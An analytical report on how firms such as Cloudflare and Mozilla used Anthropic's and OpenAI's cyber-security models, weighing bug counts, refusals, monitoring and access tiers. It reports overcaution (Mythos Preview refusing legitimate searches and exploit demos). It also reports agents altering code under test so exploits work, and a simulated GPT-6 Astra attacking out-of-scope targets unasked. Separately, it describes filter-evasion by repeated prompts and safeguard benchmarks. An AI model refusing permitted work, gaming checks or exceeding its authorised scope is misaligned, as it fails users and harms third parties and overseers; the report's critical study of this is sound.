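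Refusals are another practical problem. Cloudflare received a version of Mythos Preview through Glasswing without the additional safeguards of Anthropic's public models, but the model still refused some legitimate work. It refused to search one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it confirmed several serious memory bugs but would not write a demonstration exploit. A firm running thousands of tasks needs to know whether an agent found nothing or did not search properly. Cloudflare's harness therefore reruns any search in which the agent reports no findings.

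Benchmarks have one clear advantage: their answers are known. Nobody has a list of every flaw in Cloudflare's code, so the company does not claim to know what share of them it misses. With the first version of its method, one run found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and repeated runs still turn up new ones.

### Cloudflare's results

Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare's team thought the false positive rate was better than that of human testers, but Anthropic published neither the rate nor the comparison. Cloudflare's account that month covered more than fifty repositories and gave no total for the bugs found.

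That account is more useful on chaining, which means combining several bugs into one attack. A chain might begin with a "use-after-free" bug, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. An attacker who controls what the program stores there next may be able to read and change other parts of memory. The attacker can then make the program run fragments of its own code in a harmful order and eventually take over the system. Engineers might leave each bug in a backlog for years because it looks minor by itself. Mythos Preview could work out how such bugs fit together, write the attack, run it, read the error when it failed and try again.

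Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same harness. The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned further than the company expected, but they tended to stop before completing the chain. Because the harness was the same, this is fairly good evidence that the difference in chaining came from the model. It is weaker evidence about how many bugs each model can find, because Cloudflare gave no counts for the other models and had used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths.

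By June the system covered well over a hundred repositories. Cloudflare published the following running totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| First reports from the discovery harness | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Total after adding findings from another harness | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Set aside as low risk or belonging to another repository | 1,154 |
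| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

These figures are not an updated count of the 2,000 bugs in Anthropic's report, because by June Cloudflare was swapping models in and out and having one model check another's findings. Mythos Preview therefore cannot be credited with all 7,245. AI agents also made most of the decisions about which findings to keep. Cloudflare deliberately sets the hunters to report too much, since a trivial bug may be one link in a chain, and relies on the later stages to remove the noise.

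The June account makes a strong case for the harness. The share of findings rejected at the first check fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare attributes to the mapping agent giving the other agents better information. The biggest improvement in quality came when the hunters got a sandbox where they could crash compiled programs. Different models also found different bugs in the same code, so some of the gain probably comes from running several models and running them often. The hunters use nearly all the computing budget. A full scan of a complex repository can take hours (the longest took just over 14), so Cloudflare runs these scans periodically rather than on every code change.

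Of the participants that have published detailed accounts, Cloudflare is the most critical of the model, but even it called Mythos Preview a real step forward. Firms with poor results have less reason to publish them. Cloudflare sells security services and now offers customers one built on this harness.

### Mozilla and the tenfold increase

On 21 April Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with early access to Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Anthropic, which lists Mozilla as an external tester, said the total was more than ten times the number Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude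 Opus 4.6.

Both the model and the search method changed between the two releases. In February, Anthropic's researchers sent Mozilla results from an AI search. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026) counts more than a dozen confirmed flaws from that method, followed by dozens more that drew on Mozilla's own expertise. Mozilla built its own harness only after fixing the first batch, on top of the systems it already used for fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs). The Firefox 148 figure therefore probably reflects an older model and a much less developed search.

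Mozilla credits both better models and better ways of using them. Its new harness was already finding an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, before Mozilla switched to Mythos Preview. The switch improved the whole process, from finding possible bugs to demonstrating and explaining them. But Mozilla's account has no figures comparing two models on the same files at the same cost, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the way it was used.

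Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total includes the 271 in Firefox 150, 41 reported from outside Mozilla and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the same harness and a third from older techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for roughly 308 of the 423 (the 271 plus about 37), and the other models for about 37. The gap is wide, but Mozilla does not say how long each model searched or whether the other models had already found the easier bugs.

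April may also have been exceptional because Mozilla was searching old code with a new method. One flaw was 20 years old. In another, a special HTML table setting let a page bypass the usual limit on how many rows a cell can span, and a count above 65,535 overflowed the 16 bits Firefox had set aside for it. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years, although a tiny test triggers it. Once engineers have fixed such a backlog, later searches may find fewer bugs, even with a better model.

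Mozilla usually rates a bug "high severity" based on how Firefox crashes, and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort. The rating therefore does not mean that Mozilla had a working attack. An attacker would usually need several such bugs to get through the browser's layers of protection. Not building exploits leaves more time for fixing bugs, but it also leaves unclear how many of the 271 bugs would have been useful to a real attacker.

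### Banks and security vendors

Banks have disclosed much less about their results. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the bank added 1,000 outside contractors to 3,000 of its own staff to work through flaws found by Mythos and other AI models. The contractors arrived in the second quarter, according to *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026). Chief executive Brian Moynihan told CNBC that the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but this included work on its anti-money-laundering controls.

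An outsider can't judge from these figures how well the model performed, because they leave out how many flaws the bank found, how serious they were and how many it would have found without the model. The figures do show how much labour a large bank can need to fix flaws, even when an AI model does much of the searching.

My Big Plunge's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Sparks Cybersecurity Scramble Across U.S. Banks*, which draws on other outlets' reports, describes banks finding hundreds to thousands of flaws, many of low or moderate severity and some in outdated systems that suppliers no longer support. Experts warned that banks might have to take systems offline more often to repair them. Wong (2026), in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*, reported in November that FIS, which sells software to banks, had moved to monthly security patches and was more than doubling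 its cybersecurity investment. Its customers will have to test and install those patches every month.

Anthropic reports that the security vendor Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into a release. That figure does not separate the model's effect from that of the harness or any extra hours engineers put in, and it does not show how many flaws were confirmed. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, called Mythos Preview a "significant step up" over existing models, but this was based on its own benchmark of attacks on web applications.

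Firms that buy access still need skilled staff. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike said his team had spent days working out entirely new methods before it could use Mythos effectively, My Big Plunge reported. A smaller firm might get much less from the same model in its first weeks.

### Uses other than finding bugs

Anthropic says that a Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer. An attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, presumably to make the payment look genuine. Anthropic does not name the bank or explain what the model noticed. It is also unclear whether the bank's ordinary fraud checks would have caught the transfer, so the case does not show how much the model added.

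Security teams also use these models to investigate suspected break-ins. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the security company SentinelOne says GPT-5.5 helps its analysts connect signals from different systems and focus on those that matter. Cisco says its teams work faster on incidents and on reducing exposure to attack. Neither company gives figures, such as investigation times with and without the model.

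### Few detailed results from OpenAI's participants

The same is true of most of what OpenAI has published from participants. In May it published endorsements from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and the code-security firm Snyk. None included a count of flaws or a comparison with another model, and Intel's was about work it had not yet done. OpenAI also said that early testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to run automated attack simulations on critical systems and to confirm serious vulnerabilities, and it promised technical details later.

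The more specific results came from OpenAI's own staff. They used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two high-severity flaws in Google's Chrome browser, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In a separate project, OpenAI found three critical flaws in a popular database. Customers may achieve less than the developer's own experts.

Any gain a participant sees with one of OpenAI's cyber models may come from fewer refusals rather than greater capability. OpenAI did not expect the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to beat GPT-5.5 on every test.

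Cloudflare again provides the most detailed account of a participant using OpenAI's models. In *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*, Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues describe an invitation-only service that uses GPT-5.6-Cyber to map a customer's code, search it for flaws and check the findings. The service adds information from Cloudflare's network, such as how much traffic reaches the vulnerable code, whether anyone has probed it and which protections already cover it. A flaw on a busy, unprotected page can then take priority over one on a page that nobody visits. The account explains the method well but reports no results.

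### Keeping agents within their authorised scope

A human tester knows that permission to attack a client's website does not extend to the company that hosts it. An agent, however, may attack a system it has no permission to touch because that is the easiest route to its goal. Cloudflare's agents took a similar shortcut on a small scale when they changed the code under test to make their exploits work.

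In September the UK AI Security Institute reported a more serious example from simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, a pre-release version sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment. Such an attack reaches victims through software or services they depend on. The simulation harmed no real system and cannot show how often this would happen at a participating firm. But participants often work with fewer filters than the public does, so they have to take the possibility seriously.

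Developers can train a model to stay within some limits. In May, OpenAI illustrated its access tiers with a request to break into a live server and run a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered a safer check, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a tool to do it. By August, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse to look for weak points in production systems, according to SiliconANGLE. However, Cloudflare found Mythos Preview's refusals inconsistent, so a firm would be unwise to rely on a model's refusals alone.

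Cloudflare kept its own search away from its live network. Hunter agents run their attacks in a sandbox. If an agent needs another operating system or a production configuration file, it adds a request to a list, and the task usually waits until a person supplies the item. Agents had written to this list 25,472 times by June. However, when the harness itself runs inside Docker, a common tool for isolating programs, the sandbox starts only if the operator turns off two of Docker's restrictions, which weakens the outer layer of isolation.

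In its service for customers, Cloudflare enforces the model's limits outside the model. Each investigation starts with one application that the customer has authorised. Software checks every action against an access policy before it runs, and logs it. The harness treats text in code and logs as evidence and never as instructions, which helps guard against commands an attacker might plant there. The model cannot apply its own patches, and the customer decides whether to use them. Customers may let Cloudflare deploy new firewall rules, but Sanderson and colleagues explain that staff first test these on invented requests.

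Such limits are easiest to apply when an agent only reads code and tests copies of it. In a penetration test, the agent has to reach running systems, so the firm also needs to control which addresses the agent can contact. Anthropic's two higher tiers already require limits on outgoing network traffic. These can stop an agent from connecting to a third party's server, but not from misusing a system it is allowed to reach.

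## How many flaws did participants find, and how reliable are the counts?

Cloudflare and Mozilla published their own figures, but the only public figures for most participants are two totals from Anthropic. The company announced more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in May and at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in October. These totals are not directly comparable, because the May total covers only severe flaws, while the October total covers flaws of every severity.

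### The May total

Anthropic published the first total, 10,000 flaws, on 22 May, about six weeks after Glasswing began. That is an average of about 200 for each of its roughly 50 partners. Anthropic wrote that after one month, most partners had each found hundreds of severe flaws in their software. It did not explain in the announcement how it had collected the numbers, how many partners had sent any, or who had rated the severity.

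It is not entirely clear who found the 10,000 flaws. Anthropic credits "we and our approximately 50 partners" in one passage and the partners alone in another. Its own scans of open-source software had also found 6,202 flaws that the model rated severe. If the total included those, the partners would have found only about 3,800, or 76 each on average, which hardly fits the claim that most had found hundreds. Anthropic again credited the partners alone when it enlarged the project in June, so the 10,000 probably excludes its own scans.

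Those scans do give some idea of how far a count can shrink on review. Independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated severe. About 91% were real, but only 62% were real and severe. If the partners' 10,000 were also unreviewed ratings and shrank at the same rate, about 6,200 would remain. However, some partners may have checked their findings before reporting them.

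### The October survey

The October figure comes from a survey of some partners, covering April to July. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) describes 33 reports, while Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* describes 33 organisations. Both are right if each organisation sent one report. But a large company could have sent one for each division, in which case fewer than 33 organisations took part.

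Anthropic's own open-source scans added 5,500 verified flaws between April and October, bringing the combined total to 134,500. Help Net Security reported that more than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, were rated high or critical. That figure includes both the partners' findings and Anthropic's, so the partners found between about 27,500 and 33,000 of the severe flaws, depending on how many of Anthropic's 5,500 were severe.

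The closest comparison with May is therefore roughly 30,000 severe flaws against 10,000. This threefold increase is weak evidence that each partner was finding more. Glasswing had grown from about 50 partners to about 200, the newer Mythos 5 had replaced Mythos Preview, and the survey covered nearly four months. Some of the partners behind the May total may not have answered the survey. CNA also reported that the 33,000 flaws were only those rated "so far".

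The meaning of "verified" is less clear. ETV Bharat, CNA and Help Net Security all repeat the word without saying who verified the flaws. It could mean that an engineer reproduced the flaw, or only that a second AI agent failed to disprove it. The definition can change the count substantially. Cloudflare's June total fell by almost half between validation and the hand-over to engineers, and the company could reasonably have given either number in a survey.

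ETV Bharat also reports that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Mozilla rated two-thirds of its Firefox flaws "high", while Cloudflare rated a fifth of its bugs high or critical. Firefox may have had worse bugs, or Mozilla may have used a lower threshold for "high". Adding such ratings together gives a total that isn't based on a single standard.

The survey total may also count some flaws more than once. If two banks find the same flaw in a shared library and both report it, the total rises by two, although one patch would fix it.

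Punto Informatico puts the number of patches so far at more than 9,300. That is equal to about 7% of the combined total, but the repair rate is uncertain because fewer than half of the respondents disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Their repairs were often still under way. If 16 of the 33 respondents gave a figure, found an average number of flaws each and made all 9,300 patches, they would have fixed about 15% of their roughly 63,000 flaws. The real rate could be well above or below that.

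### Could the true figure be five times higher?

CNA reported that Anthropic considered its figures an undercount, because only a limited number of partners had answered, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Multiplying the partners' findings by five gives at least 645,000 flaws.

The survey's average is about 3,900 flaws per report, but a few large firms could account for most of the flaws. If three very large software companies each reported 35,000 flaws and the other 30 respondents each reported 800, the total would still be 129,000 and the average about 3,900, even though no respondent had found close to that number.

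Suppose that 33 separate organisations answered the survey and that Glasswing had 200 partners. The total for all partners would be five times the reported figure if the other 167 had found about 3,090 flaws each, which is about 79% of the respondents' average. The table shows how much the estimated total depends on assumptions about those 167 partners.

| Assumption about the 167 other partners | Total flaws | Multiple of 129,000 |
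|---|---|---|
| Each found as many as the average respondent | 782,000 | 6.1 |
| Seventeen joined in April and match the average; 150 joined in June and found half as many | 489,000 | 3.8 |
| All resemble the smaller firms in the invented example | 263,000 | 2.0 |
| Twelve resemble the very large firms in the example and the rest the smaller ones | 673,000 | 5.2 |

The second assumption is there because partners who joined in June had at most two months before the end of July. Some had less, since each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. A newcomer might also spend its first weeks building a harness. But a first search may clear a backlog, as Mozilla's perhaps did, so a partner with half the time may still find more than half as many flaws.

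Firms also chose whether to respond. Teams with impressive results and good records probably find it easier to fill in a survey than teams that have barely started, which would make the average too high. The average could instead be too low if the companies with the most findings were too busy fixing them to respond, or if their lawyers objected to disclosing the number. Several launch partners maintain enormous amounts of software, so a handful of missing answers from them could matter more than a hundred from smaller organisations.

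Double counting aside, the partners' true total is probably well above 129,000, because most partners seem to be missing from the survey. "At least five times" is a much stronger claim, because it requires the missing partners to closely resemble the respondents, and the published totals don't establish that. Anthropic could make the estimate easier to judge, without revealing any flaw, by publishing the median, the share from the five largest reports and the number of respondents who had joined in June.

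### What outsiders can check

Partners mostly search their own software and can fix it without announcing anything. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, this means outsiders can measure only Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Those scans account for about 4% of the 134,500 flaws.

Anthropic first records each open-source finding in a public ledger as a hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that when the disclosure period ends, the entry links to a card giving the project, the type of flaw, its severity and the original data behind the hash. Anyone can then recompute the hash from that data to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the finding since, though a match does not prove that the flaw is real. Withdrawn findings stay in the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

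Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks that use them, has been the most persistent outside auditor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 7,349 public ledger entries at the start of November, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. Removing those leaves 5,276, close to the 5,500 verified open-source flaws that Anthropic announced in October. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the 5,276 may include some unverified reports. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 of these straight to maintainers who asked for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

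Garrity also questions how Anthropic's stated true positive rate, the share of checked findings that prove real, could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. The duplicates are a weak objection, because a flaw that someone else has already reported is still real, but the withdrawals are a better one. Cornelißen likewise accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but thinks another part misreads the figures.

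Results were worse for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By November, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had reached a decision on 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck reports that he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six (24%) low severity. One project cannot represent thousands, and Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves triage to the maintainers. But the gap between 94% and 24% shows why it matters whether an engineer has checked a flaw that a partner calls "verified".

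VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the CVE catalogue in 2026 by early November, of which 442 credited Anthropic. The 33 survey reports alone contain more flaws than the catalogue gained in that period. Both counts can be right, since a bank that repairs its own payment system has no reason to publish an entry. But most of the flaws in the survey must be ones that outsiders will never see described.

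In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also found something "fishy" in the data that he could not explain. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, which would help attackers, but that reason does not apply to the counting method, which the May announcement also left out.

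The endorsements that OpenAI published from its participants in May contained no counts to check.

### Exploitable, new and fixed in time

Even a perfect count would not show how serious the flaws are. Anthropic says Mythos Preview built a working exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to confirm that it has reached a genuine bank. In a total of 129,000, a flaw like this counts the same as a bug that can only crash a test program.

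Whether attackers exploit a flaw is one measure of how useful it is to them. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and Garrity takes this as evidence against the alarm at Glasswing's launch. The finding weakens any claim that attackers were about to use most of these flaws, but the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. The count covers only published flaws, so it is not evidence about flaws inside partners' private systems.

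The counts also don't show how many of the flaws would have been found anyway. In May Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Customers of its Claude Security tool had used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. That model would presumably have found some of the partners' 129,000 flaws too. Several partners said the Mythos models had saved them months or even years in finding the same number of flaws, according to ETV Bharat. A head start is meant to save time, but the partners' claim also implies that they expected to find many of these flaws eventually.

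Duplicates in the open-source ledger are slight evidence that different people are finding the same flaws. The number of duplicates rose from two in early September to about 1,670 two months later. Garrity argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first, which would support searching early. However, VulnCheck noted in September that Anthropic updated the ledger in bulk, so the ledger's dates do not show when each finding became public. Much of the rise could come from a single update.

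The survey's incomplete patch counts cannot show whether partners fixed flaws before attackers exploited them. That would require the dates on which a partner found each flaw, released the patch and got it installed, and the date of any first attack.

### The promised 90-day report

Anthropic promised at launch to report publicly within 90 days, which meant by 6 July. In June, *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), by the critic flyingpenguin, advised readers to postpone purchasing and risk decisions based on Anthropic's claims about Mythos until that date.

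The update of 22 May, on day 45, is the best candidate for the promised report. Anthropic explained in it that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become slower than finding them, gave early figures for open-source patches and advised software companies to shorten their patch cycles. This was enough to keep the promise in a literal sense, but Anthropic called the post an initial update and said that "much more detail" would follow once users had widely installed the patches.

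A 90-day report was likely to leave out many flaws, because finders usually wait 90 days after discovery before publishing, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. An unpatched flaw that a partner found on 1 May could stay private until 30 July, more than three weeks after the report's 6 July deadline. This convention did not apply to lessons and methods. It is unclear whether Anthropic published anything fuller by the deadline. The partner survey appeared three months later, on 6 October.

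## How does participants' experience reach the developer, and what does it change?

Anthropic's partner survey is one way participants' experience reaches a developer. The answers ETV Bharat reported, about flaws, patches and time saved, help a developer decide whether a programme is worth continuing, but an engineer can't use them to find which line of a malware report set off a filter.

### Conversations, applications and complaints

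Developers learn more detail from direct contact with participants. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber to a group of trusted customers before announcing it in August. In a statement that OpenAI published, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said the model had done in less than a day what earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off work. He added that fewer needless refusals helped researchers keep their momentum. An engineer who hears this can ask what the work was and where the older models got stuck. Outsiders see only the statement OpenAI chose to publish. A developer probably has time for such conversations with only a small share of its participants.

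Workshops and working groups let several firms agree on what they need. When Anthropic redesigned its data rules, it consulted the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* includes a statement, apparently from the centre, that eight members helped define who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access and when a person may look. A webinar like the one Anthropic announced for applicants on 14 October mostly passes information from the developer to the firms.

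The developer also learns from application forms what people want to do. In September, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) told an applicant at the company Fintable that the developer had adjusted the safeguards to allow the uses described in the application. This may be standard wording, so it doesn't show that Anthropic tuned its filters for one customer. Applications for Specialized Access should be more informative, because each one has to list work that the Red Team safeguards prevent.

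Reports of wrongly blocked requests would be the most useful feedback for adjusting a filter, but the companies' advice to blocked users does little to encourage them. In May, OpenAI showed the message that ordinary GPT-5.5 users could get when a filter blocked them. It suggested rephrasing the request or joining the trusted access programme. A user who rephrases successfully has no further reason to report the block. Anthropic advises approved users who are still blocked to ask their administrator whether they have access and to check that the work fits their tier. This advice is sensible, but neither company asks at that point what the user was trying to do.

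A good report would include the prompt, the purpose of the work, proof of permission and the harm the delay caused. A security team may be unable to share much of this, because the prompt could contain a client's files or describe an unpatched flaw.

### Monitoring and confidentiality

The developer can also learn directly from prompts and responses. Since 9 June, Anthropic has retained those from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform, including for business customers whose data it had previously discarded. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. If each version independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give the attacker about a 95% chance of succeeding at least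 once. A filter that checks each attempt separately may miss the attack, but the 300 together are hard to mistake for honest work.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small set of approved reviewers may open it, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

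A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation may find that the filter stopped legitimate work, so monitoring is a source of feedback as well as a defence against misuse. But the stored text often doesn't show whether the work was authorised or why a user stopped. A team may stop sending requests because it solved its problem, or because it gave up and turned to another model.

The same record is a risk for participants. At the pace of Cloudflare's less urgent patches, a stored prompt could describe an unpatched flaw for much of the 30 days. Some firms must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information. Letting an Anthropic reviewer read a prompt could break those rules even if the storage were perfectly secure.

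With zero data retention, filters can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer keeps no record of it, so nobody can later compare it with others or look into a mistaken block unless the customer provides the details. Anthropic originally required data retention for its verification programme. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, its earlier help page, told API customers with zero retention to create a separate workspace with retention turned on if they wanted to join.

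Customers objected when the June rule extended data retention to the Mythos class, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported Anthropic's response on 1 September. Under the planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the retained data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, protected by the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or activity from a stolen account. They send any alert to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read it. Customers can adopt the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

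The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Both policies leave some privacy questions open. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advised buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata, logs and safety signals, and which countries' laws apply to the servers.

Because the alerts now go to the customer, a regulated firm must staff the queue itself, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out. A large bank already has people for this, but a hospital with four security staff might struggle. The arrangement suits cases such as a stolen account, where the customer and Anthropic both want to stop the misuse. It works less well if the person responsible is on the team that reads the alerts.

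Having the customer's own staff review alerts could also reduce what Anthropic learns. The company acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing legitimate activity. When those reviewers work for the customer, Anthropic finds out which alerts were wrong only if they report back, and its announcement describes no procedure for doing so.

Anthropic had planned to make the system broadly available in the autumn but had not done so by early December. Until it does, what Anthropic learns about its safeguards from organisations exempt from retention depends heavily on what they choose to tell it.

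### From complaints to more permissive models

In April Anthropic planned to introduce its new cyber safeguards with an Opus model and refine them there, because Opus posed less risk than Mythos Preview. Mistakes would then show up in ordinary work before the safeguards were needed for a more dangerous model.

One mistaken refusal was reported almost at once. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a question to Claude Code about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code rejected the question as a violation of the cyber rules. The filter may have reacted because attackers can abuse such scripts, but the developer was only looking for interesting ways to use the settings. A single account doesn't show how common such errors were.

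Anthropic opened the original verification programme along with those safeguards, so that professionals could ask for fewer blocks. In August it promised vetted defenders fewer blocks on Opus and Sonnet models, and in October it introduced the three tiers. The timing is consistent with a response to complaints, but Anthropic had announced the verification programme before the safeguards were in use, so at least part of the change was planned.

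OpenAI went further and changed the model itself. Its trusted access programme first loosened the outer filters, but the refusals that came from training remained. In May OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber to reduce these too, but security researchers kept running into refusals. In August OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber addressed their feedback. On OpenAI's internal test of sensitive requests, the share that the cyber model completed rose from 57.3% to 95.0%.

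GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses fewer requests than the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did worse when OpenAI tested how well the models found vulnerabilities and wrote reports on them. OpenAI thinks this was because the cyber model sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. A defender who complained only about refusals might therefore get a model that refuses less often but writes less detailed reports.

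The pressure grew in July, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. The following month, OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue, which removed the outer filters for approved defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said the launch closed the gap that had left Hugging Face's responders without frontier models. Daybreak Blue gives defenders another supplier if they are approved before an attack, but it cannot change how Anthropic's models behave.

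OpenAI started cautiously with GPT-6 Astra, saying on 1 September that a small group of "alpha testers" would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to watch how the model performed for these testers and widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", meaning that it helped defenders while offering less to attackers. Forlini's report gives no error rate or other threshold for that decision.

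At the end of November, approval for Blue alone still did not loosen Astra's safeguards. The alpha testers may have found problems, OpenAI may have needed more evidence, or it may have preferred to offer defenders other models. OpenAI's published terms don't show which explanation is right.

Complaints also continued. In November, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reported that some researchers felt the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

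### What the two safeguard tests measured

Anthropic tested its new tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out attacks with several stages under realistic constraints. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each setting. Help Net Security reported these results:

| Safeguard setting | Runs blocked | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
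| No special access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point in the run | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model completed 68% of the runs under Red Team Access, compared with 67.6% with no safeguards. The other 16 runs failed for reasons other than a block. On these tasks, the remaining filters therefore had almost no effect on what an authorised tester could do.

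Under Defense Access, most of the 46 blocks were probably correct, because every challenge was an attack and this tier excludes most attack work. The four completed runs matter more for safety, since they show how often an attack was completed. "Blocked at some point" also doesn't show how far the other runs got, because a block on the first step would count the same as one just before the last.

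These results do not show how often the tier blocks a defender who is analysing malware or checking a reported flaw, because the benchmark contains no such everyday requests. The closest evidence is the absence of blocks under Red Team Access, where attack simulation is permitted, but that sample is small. If the 50 runs were independent, the true block rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. If repeated attempts at a challenge always had the same outcome, there would be only ten independent observations, and the rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%.

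OpenAI tested the models on individual requests for advanced attack work. GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards completed 1.5% of the requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning setting but did not state how many requests it used. TechRadar noted in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that it could not verify the figures independently.

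TechRadar also described the requests as ones defenders usually make when they analyse code or look for vulnerabilities, which is broader than OpenAI's own description. One example OpenAI published is a request for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. A red team might need such a tool for an authorised test, but a thief could use the cookies to get into someone's accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while Sol and the older cyber model refused. Whether those refusals were mistakes depends on who was asking, so the 1.5% does not mean that Sol wrongly blocked 98.5% of honest work.

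A refusal rate has no clear meaning until someone decides which requests the model should answer. In another of OpenAI's cyber tests, which Forlini reported, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI presented Astra's higher rate as an improvement because it considered the requests inappropriate. In the August test, it treated a higher completion rate as the improvement. Both interpretations can be right, since one test concerned a model for general release and the other a model for vetted users.

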